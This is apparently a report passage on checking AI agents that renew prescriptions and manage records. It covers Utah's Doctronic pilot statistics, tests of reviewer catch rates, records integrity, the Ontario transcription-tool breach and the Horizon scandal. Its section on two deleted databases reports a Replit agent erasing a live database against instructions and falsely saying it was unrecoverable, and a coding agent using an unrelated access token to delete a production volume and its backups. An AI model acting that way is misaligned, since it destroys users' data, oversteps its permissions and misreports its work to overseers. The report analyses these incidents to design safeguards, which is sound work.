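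Accounts of the pilot differ on two points. Nonalgorithmic describes 250 and 1,000 requests in each group of medicines, whereas the agreement counts patients across the whole system. If the agreement's count applies, the first stage covers little more than one patient per medicine. Nonalgorithmic also describes the software as eventually working on its own and calling a clinician only when its own rules require it, but the agreement keeps the monthly sample. A doctor was still approving every renewal in January, when Fortune (2026) reported that an AI was prescribing with "no doctor required".

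The agreement suspends some rules but is not an endorsement of the product. Utah's licensing division promises not to act against the company for practising without a licence, or against a doctor who is named as the prescriber and relies on the software without dealing with the patient. Injured patients can still sue. The company must log every decision, report each month how often doctors agreed with the software, and pass on complaints and any harm it learns of. Either side may end the arrangement at any time. Federal law still applies, and Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the software meets the FDA's definition of a medical device. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the agency's permission.

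The agreement lists measures such as how often doctors and the software agree, but sets no minimum score. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy was stricter with Legion, whose software renews psychiatric medicines. It requires more than 98 percent agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. A third company, Nolla Health, is allowed to write *initial* prescriptions for acne, also with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

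### What a run without errors proves

Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of renewals wrong and its errors are unrelated. The chance that *n* renewals contain no error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1.2 percent, there is only about a 5 percent chance that 250 renewals contain no error. So if doctors find no errors in 250 renewals, and would have noticed any, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1.2 percent. In general, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 renewals without an error, the bound is about 0.3 percent.

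Doctors do not notice every error. With a catch rate of *s*, a renewal leads to a *detected* error with probability *s* × *p*, and the bound becomes:

3 / (*n* × *s*)

| Catch rate | Upper bound after 250 clean cases | Upper bound after 1,000 | Clean cases needed to get below 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.2 percent | 0.3 percent | 3,000 |
| 60 percent | 2.0 percent | 0.5 percent | 5,000 |
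| 50 percent | 2.4 percent | 0.6 percent | 6,000 |
| 33 percent | 3.6 percent | 0.9 percent | 9,000 |

The lowest catch rate in the table comes from Biro and colleagues, who measured it when doctors edited faulty replies to patients. The last column uses the break-even rate from the earlier cost example, about one error in 1,000 renewals. With that example's invented costs, even 1,250 renewals without a detected error would not justify ending individual checks.

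Doctors will usually find a few errors, which raises the bound. Legion's first pass mark allows four disagreements in 250 requests, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.6 percent. The second allows nine in 1,000, which is compatible with a rate of up to 1.6 percent.

The formula also works only if later patients resemble the earlier ones. People who try a chatbot first may be younger and healthier than those who follow. If only 25 of the first 250 patients have failing kidneys, a clean result puts an upper limit of about 12 percent on the error rate in that group, even with perfect checking. Reviewers must also set the number of cases in advance. An agent that errs in 1 percent of renewals has about an 8 percent chance of handling 250 without a mistake, so a company that restarts the count after every error will eventually get a clean run.

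### What Utah's data show

In October 2026, the public radio station KUER published figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project had obtained from Doctronic's reports to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns. Doctronic has cited 97 percent agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

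If the 13 came from the renewals that the AI completed, doctors raised safety concerns about at least 2.2 percent of them, so the bound for an error-free run does not apply to this pilot. These concerns do not mean that 13 patients were harmed, since in the first stage a doctor can stop a renewal before it goes out.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the first reviewing physician agreed with the software's renewals in 91 percent of cases during the first five months. When that physician wanted more information about a case, a second one reviewed it. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

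A second opinion is a reasonable way to settle a disagreement, but counting a renewal as wrong only when both doctors reject it hides errors. Suppose each doctor independently misses half of all wrong renewals. The first doctor questions half of them, and the second approves half of those, so three quarters of the wrong renewals count as agreement with the software. On these assumptions, if both doctors rejected 13 renewals, there would be about 52 wrong renewals in total.

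In the same five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred 28 percent to a doctor. Physicians considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious. The 72 percent must have a different base from the October figures, in which the AI completed at most about a quarter of requests. Some patients may have dropped out or failed the identity check before the software made a recommendation.

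The pilot's size is a problem for the third stage. It completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months, so a 5 to 10 percent sample would give doctors between three and seven to check each month. If the error rate rose to 2 percent and doctors caught half the errors in the renewals they reviewed, they would need to review about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error. Even at 10 percent, that would take almost four years. A clinic should therefore set a minimum number of cases as well as a percentage, and keep checking every case if it has too few to meet the minimum. The same applies to an office that samples the records an agent has discarded.

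Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first stage after seven months. If the 250 renewals are counted separately for each group of medicines, that would explain the delay. The agreement lists at least nine classes of medicine, so 600 renewals would average at most about 67 per class.

### Agreement with doctors and correctness

An agent can match doctors' decisions very often without having any judgement. If 95 percent of renewal requests are appropriate, software that approves every request will match careful doctors' decisions 95 percent of the time but miss every request that should be refused. The share of inappropriate requests it approves is a more informative figure.

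Doctors and software can also agree because both lack the same information. The Utah reviewers judged renewals on what the AI had gathered. Some medicines on the list, including levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be used safely. In a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They point out that its rules cannot use data it does not have as grounds for referring a case. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, when the first reviewers withheld agreement, they wanted more information, such as confirmatory laboratory results.

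In its proposal to the state, Doctronic says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise weighed the benefits of access to patients' records against the information doctors ordinarily have when they renew. This comparison can fairly show that the software is no worse than current practice, but it does not show that the renewals are right, because a doctor who renews without looking at a blood test can also be wrong.

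The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Disagreement is a poor measure of error. In a study by Doctronic of 500 urgent-care visits, the software's leading diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19 percent of cases, and expert reviewers judged the software better in 36.1 percent of those. But two doctors can agree because they overlooked the same thing, so the AI's matching their rate of agreement does not rule out shared mistakes.

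To measure correctness, reviewers would need to see the patient's full chart and decide on each request before seeing what the software did. The clinic would also have to follow patients long enough to learn whether the renewed medicine harmed them. The state has begun an independent review, although Nonalgorithmic describes the reviewers as ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor.

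### The dispute over the pilot

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, arguing that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, said he often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument in May 2026.

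The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The strength of that argument depends on what share of the software's errors the physicians catch, which the published results do not include. Review by a doctor who sees only the information the software collected also cannot address the board's point about changes the software never asked about.

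Other evidence favours the state. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between doctors and software as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. With so few renewals, the absence of serious incidents is weak evidence about rare harms.

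Critics also object to who sets the standard. Bressman describes a pattern in which companies define their own benchmarks, persuade regulators to accept them, and deploy their systems while promising to study performance later. He would prefer something like a medical licence, with common tests before an AI may practise and monitoring afterwards. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, found little information about how well the system performs and, when she wrote, no plan for independent evaluation.

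### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

A clinic can estimate *s* by planting errors. Someone who is not reviewing prepares renewals with known faults, mixes them with real ones, and counts how many of the planted ones the reviewers stop. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag.

Suppose a clinic plants 40 faulty renewals among 2,000 real ones and its doctors catch 20. The estimated catch rate is 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 35 to 65 percent. With 100 planted errors and 50 caught, the interval narrows to about 40 to 60 percent. A cautious clinic uses the lower end of its interval in the formula, which is 35 percent in the 40-error test. After 250 renewals with no real errors detected, that catch rate gives an upper bound of 3.4 percent on the error rate, almost three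 times the bound for perfect checking.

The planted errors should resemble those the agent might make. A dose ten times too high is easy to see, but reviewers are less likely to notice that a specialist stopped the drug last month or that the last potassium test is two years old. The clinic should report the catch rate for each type of error separately, because the average can look good when most of the planted errors are easy to catch. If reviewers cannot see laboratory results, the clinic should plant errors that only those results reveal, and expect a catch rate near zero.

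It should also plant errors sparingly. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool among other objects. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If every tenth renewal contains a planted error, reviewers will probably be more alert than they would be with a reliable agent, so the test will overstate their usual catch rate.

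The catch rate also depends on workload. A clinic that measures the rate when doctors review 20 renewals a day cannot assume it will hold at 100 a day, so it should record the number of cases and the time spent on each with the rate. If opening and reading a laboratory report takes 30 seconds and the typical review lasts ten seconds, the doctors are approving most renewals without reading the report. The clinic can confirm this if its log records which documents they opened.

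A second method, which needs no planted errors, is to have two doctors independently check the same renewals. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds ten, and six are on both lists. The first doctor caught six of the second's ten, a catch rate of about 60 percent. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20 errors, of which they found 16. This total is too low if both doctors miss the same hard cases. The Utah procedure cannot produce this estimate because the second doctor sees only renewals that the first has questioned. It could if the second doctor also checked a random share of the renewals that the first approved.

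### Whether it is right to plant errors in live care

A prescription planted to test reviewers could reach a pharmacy, distract a doctor from a real patient, or prompt a phone call to somebody who doesn't exist. Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them. But a clinic that never tests its reviewers relies on a safeguard of unknown quality to protect every patient, and patients have not agreed to that either.

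The risk from planted cases is manageable if the clinic never alters a real patient's chart. It can use invented patients, or copies of old cases with the identities changed, and have the software block these cases from being sent outside the clinic, whatever the reviewer decides. The clinic should test that block before planting the first case. The first stage of a pilot like Utah's suits this method well because nothing is sent before a doctor approves it. In the second stage, the clinic can make an invented renewal look as though the software has already sent it.

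The clinic should tell reviewers in advance that some cases are tests, without saying which ones, and give them the answer as soon as they decide. It should allow time for the added work so that real patients do not wait longer. It should use the results to improve the checking and not to discipline individuals, or doctors will protect themselves by questioning everything. If the clinic plans to publish the results as research, it should ask an ethics committee first.

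### What should bring back full checking

The evidence from the first stages applies to one version of the agent working on one kind of case. Before a clinic reduces checking, it should write down which events will lead it to increase checking again.

| Event | Why earlier results may no longer apply | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or changed settings | Doctors checked a different agent | Check every action again and restart the count |
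| New medicine or patient group | Earlier cases included few or none like it | Check every case in that group |
| A serious error | The cause may affect other cases | Stop or check all similar actions, and look back at past ones |
| Unexplained change in the referral rate | The agent or its patients have changed | Check every action until someone finds the cause |
| Lower catch rate or much shorter reviews | The sample no longer detects errors as well | Reduce the workload and test the reviewers again |

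Suppliers may change a model without telling their customers, so the contract should require notice. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, calls for continued monitoring after deployment, especially when someone updates the underlying model. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a supplier makes significant changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Doctronic's proposal includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the software in the third stage may differ from what doctors checked in the first. The three-stage plan has no step for starting again after such a change.

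A small adjustment to a system can matter as much as a new model. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines, since doctors found many referrals overly cautious. If the system approved all of those cases, the share of renewals it approves would rise from 72 to about 81 percent. The additional cases would be the ones closest to the limit, and the earlier approvals provide little evidence about them. The state's office has welcomed the caution and is in no hurry to reduce it.

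Before switching to a new version of an agent, a clinic can run it on old cases and have doctors examine every decision that differs. This quickly exposes large changes, but it cannot test how the new version questions a patient, because the patients' answers in old cases are already recorded.

The referral rate is useful because the clinic can monitor it without any extra review. If an agent handles 200 cases a month and normally refers 28 percent of them, chance alone will rarely take the number of monthly referrals outside a range of about 37 to 75. A fall to 25 deserves more urgent attention than a rise to 85, because a fall may mean the agent has begun approving cases it used to refer. A steady rate does not prove that the agent is safe, since it could still be referring the wrong cases.

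After a serious error, checking everything the agent does is the safer choice until the clinic knows the cause, because it cannot know before then how far the problem extends. A narrower check may be enough, however. If the agent misreads an interaction between two heart drugs, for example, the clinic may only need to check its work on heart medicines during the investigation.

### Reviewers who lose practice

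The catch rate can fall because reviewers do less of the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such software at the end of 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

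Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced and had already learned to work without help.

The study was observational, so other changes between the two periods may explain the result. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the statistical adjustment did not capture. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, and three months is too short to tell whether the effect lasts. A stronger test would assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then compare both groups' unaided performance.

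Reviewing a prescription is different from watching a video for small growths, so the 6-point fall shouldn't be applied to renewals. The concern is still reasonable, because a doctor who once handled 30 renewals a day and now sees two in a monthly sample gets much less practice at spotting errors in ordinary ones. If the share of errors the doctor catches falls from 60 to 40 percent, the monthly report will show a third fewer errors even though the agent has not improved. A manager could mistake that for progress and reduce the sample further.

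Clinics can guard against this by repeating the planted-error test regularly and by having doctors decide some renewals from the chart, without seeing the agent's answer. Those cases keep the doctors in practice. Comparing their decisions with the agent's also measures agreement better than asking them to approve a decision the agent has already made.

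## Checking agents that file, change and delete records

A record is information an organisation keeps as evidence of what it did or owes. People usually discover a mistake in a record much later than a mistake in a prescription, often when a patient, an auditor or a court asks for the document. By then, the staff who could have corrected it from memory may have left.

### What makes a record good evidence

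ISO (2016), the international standards body, names four qualities of a sound record in its standard 15489-1. An agent can damage each of them.

| Quality | Meaning | How an agent can damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The record really comes from the person and date shown on it | It files a letter it wrote under the manager's name |
| Reliability | The content is a full and accurate account of what happened | It replaces the minutes with a summary that omits an objection |
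| Integrity | The record is complete and unaltered | It corrects an apparent typing error in a signed contract |
| Useability | People can find, open and understand the record | It moves a letter out of the case file that explains it |

A single action can improve one quality of a record and harm another. If an agent converts 10,000 old documents to a modern format, staff can open them again, but the conversion may strip out comments and creation dates. Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records* counts the relationships between a record's components as part of its integrity. A reviewer should compare some converted files with the originals, including their comments and dates, before anyone deletes the originals.

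The software that creates a record is often a poor place to keep it. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* warns that AI systems generally lack adequate functions for managing records. It advises agencies to decide which outputs, prompts and sources to keep based on risk, and to check legal retention requirements before they authorise the destruction of any records.

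The agent's log may be a record too. The US National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains how the legal definition of a federal record applies to AI inputs, outputs and audit trails. An office that deletes agent logs after 30 days to save space may therefore be destroying records. It also loses the means to find out who changed a file. The log needs its own retention period, and the agent should not be able to edit or delete it.

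Few offices have much experience to draw on. Voight (2026) reports in *NAA Check-up* that the Australian government agencies surveyed use AI, but very few apply it to records work.

### Classifying

An agent that classifies a file usually also sets the date when the office may destroy it. If the agent labels a building contract as general correspondence, the mistake has no visible effect that day, but the office may delete the contract after two years instead of fifteen.

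The reviewer should open the document and choose a class from the written retention rules before looking at the agent's label. A sample from all files will contain mostly common types, so the office should also check some files from each class with a short retention period, because wrong labels do damage soonest there.

The review can come later, as long as it happens before the first deletion date that depends on the new labels. The safeguard is to keep the old label and its date alongside the new one. A change that shortens how long the office keeps a file deserves approval beforehand, because wrongly shortening that period normally leaves less time to correct the mistake than wrongly extending it. Keeping files too long is still a problem, especially when they hold personal data that the law requires the office to erase.

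### Editing and merging

An agent that tidies a database may find two records for a Maria Santos with the same date of birth and merge them. If the records belong to different people, the merged record now mixes their histories. The mistake gets harder to undo as staff add new entries, because someone later has to work out which woman each entry belongs to.

An agent needs approval before it merges records about people or property. The reviewer should compare the two records on an identifier that the agent did not use to match them, such as a patient number or an old address, and look for facts that cannot both be true. Two hospital stays on the same night in different cities would be enough to stop the merge. The system should keep both original records after a merge so that staff can undo it.

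For ordinary edits, the reviewer needs to see the old and new text with the differences marked, because a clean final version doesn't show what the agent removed. Ohio State University Libraries advises organisations to specify who may authorise additions to a finished record, and to mark every addition as such. An agent that finds a wrong date in signed minutes should attach a dated note and leave the minutes unchanged.

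Before an agent edits thousands of records, a reviewer should run the edit on a copy and compare totals. If the agent is only supposed to standardise postcodes, the number of records and the sum of every payment field should not change. These comparisons take minutes and can reveal a large fault that a small sample of records would miss. They cannot detect errors that cancel each other out, so the reviewer should still read some of the changed records.

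Retained versions protect the content only if the agent cannot delete them. An agent that works under a manager's login can do everything the manager can, and its changes appear in the log as the manager's. The agent should have *separate credentials* (its own account and access keys) that let it create new versions but not remove old ones. The log then shows which changes the agent made and which a person made.

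### Sharing, and the uninvited note-taker in Ontario

A reviewer must check a document before an agent shares it, unless everyone who could receive it is already entitled to see it, because sharing cannot be undone once someone has read the document. The reviewer should open any attachment or link and check the actual list of recipients, because a group such as "liver team" may include people who left years ago.

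An incident at an Ontario hospital in September 2024 shows why such lists matter. A physician had left in 2023, but the hospital never removed him from the recurring invitation to its hepatology rounds, where doctors discuss patients with liver disease. DWW's *An Otter Disaster* reports that he had used his personal email address for work meetings, against hospital policy. In 2024 he used the same address to open an account with Otter.ai, a transcription service. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario wrote to the hospital that the tool found the link in his calendar, joined the meeting of 23 September and recorded it without notice.

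The physician did not attend. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* reports that the software then emailed all 65 people on the invitation a summary with a link to the full transcript. The doctors had discussed seven patients. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks*, the transcript included patients' names, diagnoses and medical notes.

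The hospital had not compared the invitation list with its current staff before the meeting, and nobody checked who each participant was before the discussion started. The software then sent the summary without asking the physician to approve the text or the recipients. Removing him from the invitation would have prevented this breach, but a similar tool belonging to a current member of staff could still have joined.

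The hospital learned of the recording only because of the email. If the tool had sent its summary only to the account holder, the patients' details would still have left the hospital, and staff might never have known. Hospitals should therefore hold unknown participants in a virtual waiting room and block recording tools they have not approved.

### Destroying

Once a person has checked the agent's first results under a new rule, the office can handle a large batch in the following order:

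1. The agent produces a fixed list with each file's class, retention date and the rule that permits destruction. It deletes nothing.
2. A reviewer checks a random sample against the documents themselves, and checks every item in any class whose loss would be serious.
3. The system removes from the list all files under *legal hold*, an instruction to preserve material that may matter in a lawsuit or investigation.
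4. An authorised person approves the list.
5. The system moves the files to a holding area that ordinary users cannot search, and tells the departments that owned them.
6. At the end of the holding period, the system compares the list with the legal holds again and deletes what remains.

The second comparison is necessary because a lawsuit may begin while the files are waiting. Lawyers should control the list of holds, and the storage system should enforce it. An agent whose prompt tells it to respect legal holds could still delete a held file if it misreads the instruction or fails to connect the file with the case. The agent's account should also have no permission to end a hold or shorten the holding period.

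The holding period for deleted files has to be longer than it takes someone to notice that a file is missing, which may be a year if an accounts team opens it only at year end. Personal data may have to be erased sooner, so an office that handles both kinds of record needs a different period for each.

British government bodies must keep a record of why they retained or disposed of information, as the guide to managing the "digital heap" in the government's *AI Insights* series explains. For a batch deletion, this means keeping the approved list, the rule, the sample results and the approver's name after the files are deleted. A log that contains only "100,000 items deleted" would not let anyone answer a later question about a missing contract.

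### What a sample of 1,500 can show

An agent marks 100,000 records for destruction. A reviewer draws 1,500 at random and finds three that the office should keep. The best estimate of the error rate is 0.2 percent, or about 200 records in the whole list.

The sample could, by chance, have a lower error rate than the full set of records. For three errors in a sample of *n* records, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is about 7.75/*n*, compared with 3/*n* for a sample with no errors. Here the bound is 0.52 percent, or about 520 records. If the reviewer notices only 60 percent of errors, it rises to 0.86 percent, or about 860 records.

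If the list consists of duplicates, 520 mistakes may be acceptable, because the typical mistake would lose a handwritten comment on one copy while the main text survives elsewhere. Reading all 100,000 records at 30 seconds each would take about 830 hours, whereas reading the sample took 12.5.

For land records, the same result should stop the destruction. Suppose one lost deed in 50 later leads to a boundary dispute costing $20,000. The estimated 200 errors would cause four disputes, or $80,000 of harm. Reading everything at $40 an hour would cost about $33,000 and, if it caught 60 percent of the errors, prevent $48,000 of that harm. Keeping the deeds would be cheaper still. A lost medical record can injure someone who had no part in the decision, for example if it held the only note of a reaction to an anaesthetic.

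A random sample from a mixed list may include too few of the most serious cases. If 5,000 of the 100,000 records are patient files, a sample of 1,500 will contain only about 75 of them. Even if those 75 have no errors, the upper bound on the error rate for patient files is 4 percent, or 200 files. The office should therefore check patient files separately. Sampling is also no way to protect a single irreplaceable document, since the sample has only a 1.5 percent chance of including it.

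The reviewer should look for a common cause of the three errors. If all three are scanned letters with no readable date, the office can search the whole list for undated scans and take them off it. The office then has to draw a new sample, because it used the old one to choose the correction, and checking that sample again would make the corrected list look better than it is.

### The elusion test in legal disclosure

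Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over relevant documents to an opponent. Software sorts a large collection, people read what it selects, and the rest goes into a discard pile. In an *elusion test*, a reviewer reads a random sample of the discards and calculates the share that is relevant, called the *elusion rate*.

A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. If the sample of 1,500 came from 100,000 discarded documents and contained three relevant ones, the search missed about 200. If it found 5,000 relevant documents, its *recall* (the share of all relevant documents that it found) would be 5,000/5,200, or about 96 percent. A search that found only 100 would have the same elusion rate but would have missed about two thirds of the relevant documents.

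American courts have accepted the test as evidence of a reasonable search without requiring that the search find everything. In *In re Biomet* (2013), a maker of hip implants had narrowed 19.5 million documents by keyword before applying software that learned to recognise relevant ones. Its sample suggested that 0.55 to 1.33 percent of the roughly 15.6 million documents the keywords excluded were relevant, or about 86,000 to 207,000 documents. The judge still declined to make the company start again, because the likely benefit did not justify a cost in the millions.

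In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a judge ordered a sample of the documents that an ordinary keyword search had excluded, so the test isn't confined to advanced software. The protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, from the same year, also included a test of the human reviewers. An expert read 500 documents they had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded, without knowing which group each came from. Under the order, an estimated recall of 70 to 80 percent was consistent with an adequate review, but not decisive.

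Courts have ruled on reviews by generative AI far less often than on reviews by the older tools. American courts have generally let the party producing the documents choose its method, as in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), and then asked whether the search was reasonable. On that reasoning, a party may use a generative model but should expect to defend the result with a sample. The test works the same way for a generative model because the sample comes from the discarded documents, regardless of what made the selection. The party should settle on the model and its instructions before the test, and people should mark the sample without seeing the model's answers. If a lawyer rewrites the instructions after reading the sample, the test needs fresh documents.

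The elusion test cannot simply set the standard for destroying records, because documents set aside in a lawsuit still exist and the party can search them again if the test result is poor. A judge weighing cost against benefit may accept a recall of 75 percent, but an archive that lost a quarter of its deeds could not justify the loss by citing that figure.

### Two databases that agents deleted

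In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, posted on X that Replit's coding agent had erased his live database while he was testing the agent. The database had entries on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. Afterwards, it generated messages stating that it had acted without permission and that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried to restore the data anyway and succeeded.

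Lemkin had given the agent an instruction, but it could still delete data because the database did not require prior approval. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. If Lemkin had believed the false answer about restoring the data, a recoverable deletion would have become permanent, so someone should test a backup independently of the agent that caused the loss.

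Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, described a similar loss in April 2026. He was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds. The newest backup stored elsewhere was three months old, but Railway later recovered the data.

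Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and had not realised that it also allowed deletion. Separate credentials limited to the test environment would have prevented the loss if the agent could not reach any others. A holding period before Railway carried out the deletion would have made the incident minor, and the company has since added a delay to the route the agent used. An approval step would have helped only if the message had named the live volume, because a person asked to approve "delete volume" in the middle of a routine test might well have agreed.

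Having a person read the log the next morning would have helped each company only to learn what had happened. The British government's guide to software agents, in the 2025 edition of *AI Insights*, calls for monitoring and audits once a custom-built system starts to interact with live data. For deletion, an audit is more useful beforehand. An administrator can list every credential the agent can reach, then use each one to try to destroy the data and the backups on a disposable copy of the system.

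### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In the late 1990s, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015 (Mayer Brown, 2025). There had been 90 convictions for these offences in the preceding 11 years.

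Horizon could show a shortfall when no money was missing. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while a branch was recording a transfer of £8,000. Each further press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again, leaving the accounts £24,000 short. In 2019, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff had been able to alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The reliability and integrity of the records were therefore doubtful, and a change made by Fujitsu could look like the subpostmaster's own entry.

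The Post Office assumed that each disputed figure was right and looked for a dishonest person. Many subpostmasters later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. A list of similar complaints from different branches would have been evidence against the software, as would the steep rise in convictions after it was introduced. The Post Office ignored this nationwide pattern for years, whereas the lender in *Swarens* had ignored one customer's cheques. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

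English law made the Post Office's position easier to maintain. Until 1999, a prosecutor who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, reasoned that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from wrong data. Courts then returned to the common law presumption that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence ...", as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it.

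The Dalmellington fault shows what was wrong with the Law Commission's reasoning, because the figures looked normal and the user had entered the correct amount. A plausible but wrong entry filed by an agent is at least as hard to detect. Under the presumption, defendants also need evidence that their accusers hold. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Baroness Kidron asked how people could prove a fault without proper access to the system that produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

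The main argument for keeping the presumption is that requiring proof in each case would delay prosecutions. Ministers have maintained that almost all criminal cases use some computer evidence. The amendment before the Lords in March would have avoided much of that burden. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. The court would have had to satisfy itself that the rest was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited a letter from the minister describing stricter rules in France, Germany and India, where, he said, criminal justice had continued to function. Parallel Parliament records that the amendment's sponsor withdrew it after the government indicated that it would act through the rules of criminal procedure.

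Progress since then has been limited. In *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case. It approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had raised the issue. The drafts concern documents that mix what a person told a computer with what the computer produced. An agent's summary of staff emails would raise the same difficulty. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the rules on such evidence.

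The presumption therefore survived both the Victims and Courts Act and the June rules. The committee was due to meet again in July and October 2026, so a lawyer with a current case should check the minutes of those meetings. New rules could make it easier to demand information about a system, but they probably could not abolish the presumption, because it belongs to the common law. The committee accepted in *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law.

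An organisation need not apply a courtroom presumption to its own staff or customers. When someone disputes an entry that an agent made, the investigator should obtain the earlier versions, the log and a source outside the system, such as a bank statement, and share them with that person. The investigator should also search for similar complaints before deciding that the person is at fault. Until these steps are complete, the organisation should suspend any deletion that could remove the evidence.

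## Choosing which actions should trigger a request for confirmation

An office can decide in advance that certain kinds of action always need approval, but it cannot foresee everything an agent may do or every circumstance that makes an ordinary action dangerous. Software has to handle the rest while the agent works, by allowing each proposed action, blocking it, or pausing to ask a person for confirmation.

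### What makes an action unusual

Designers often want software to ask for confirmation of "unusual" actions, but the word can mean three things. An action can be rare for this user or patient, go beyond what the user asked for, or have severe or irreversible consequences if it goes wrong, even if people take it every day.

An agent that files the first Portuguese-language letter in an office's records has done something rare but harmless. If a records manager asks for a list of expired contracts and the agent deletes the contracts, it has gone beyond the request, even if it deletes expired files every night.

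Software that looks only for rare actions will miss routine ones that do harm. Suppose a woman has taken lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, at the same dose for three years. Last week a test showed that she is pregnant, and lisinopril can injure a fetus. Her doctor asks the agent to renew her usual medicines, and it prepares the order. The drug is common, the dose is ordinary and the order matches her earlier renewals, so software that compares it with past orders would rate it among the safest. *Data Cleaning*, a guide to finding faults in research data, calls wrong values within the expected range "erroneous inliers" and warns that they often escape detection. The same order would look very rare among prescriptions for pregnant women, but the software can make that comparison only if it has the test result.

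### Fixed lists of actions

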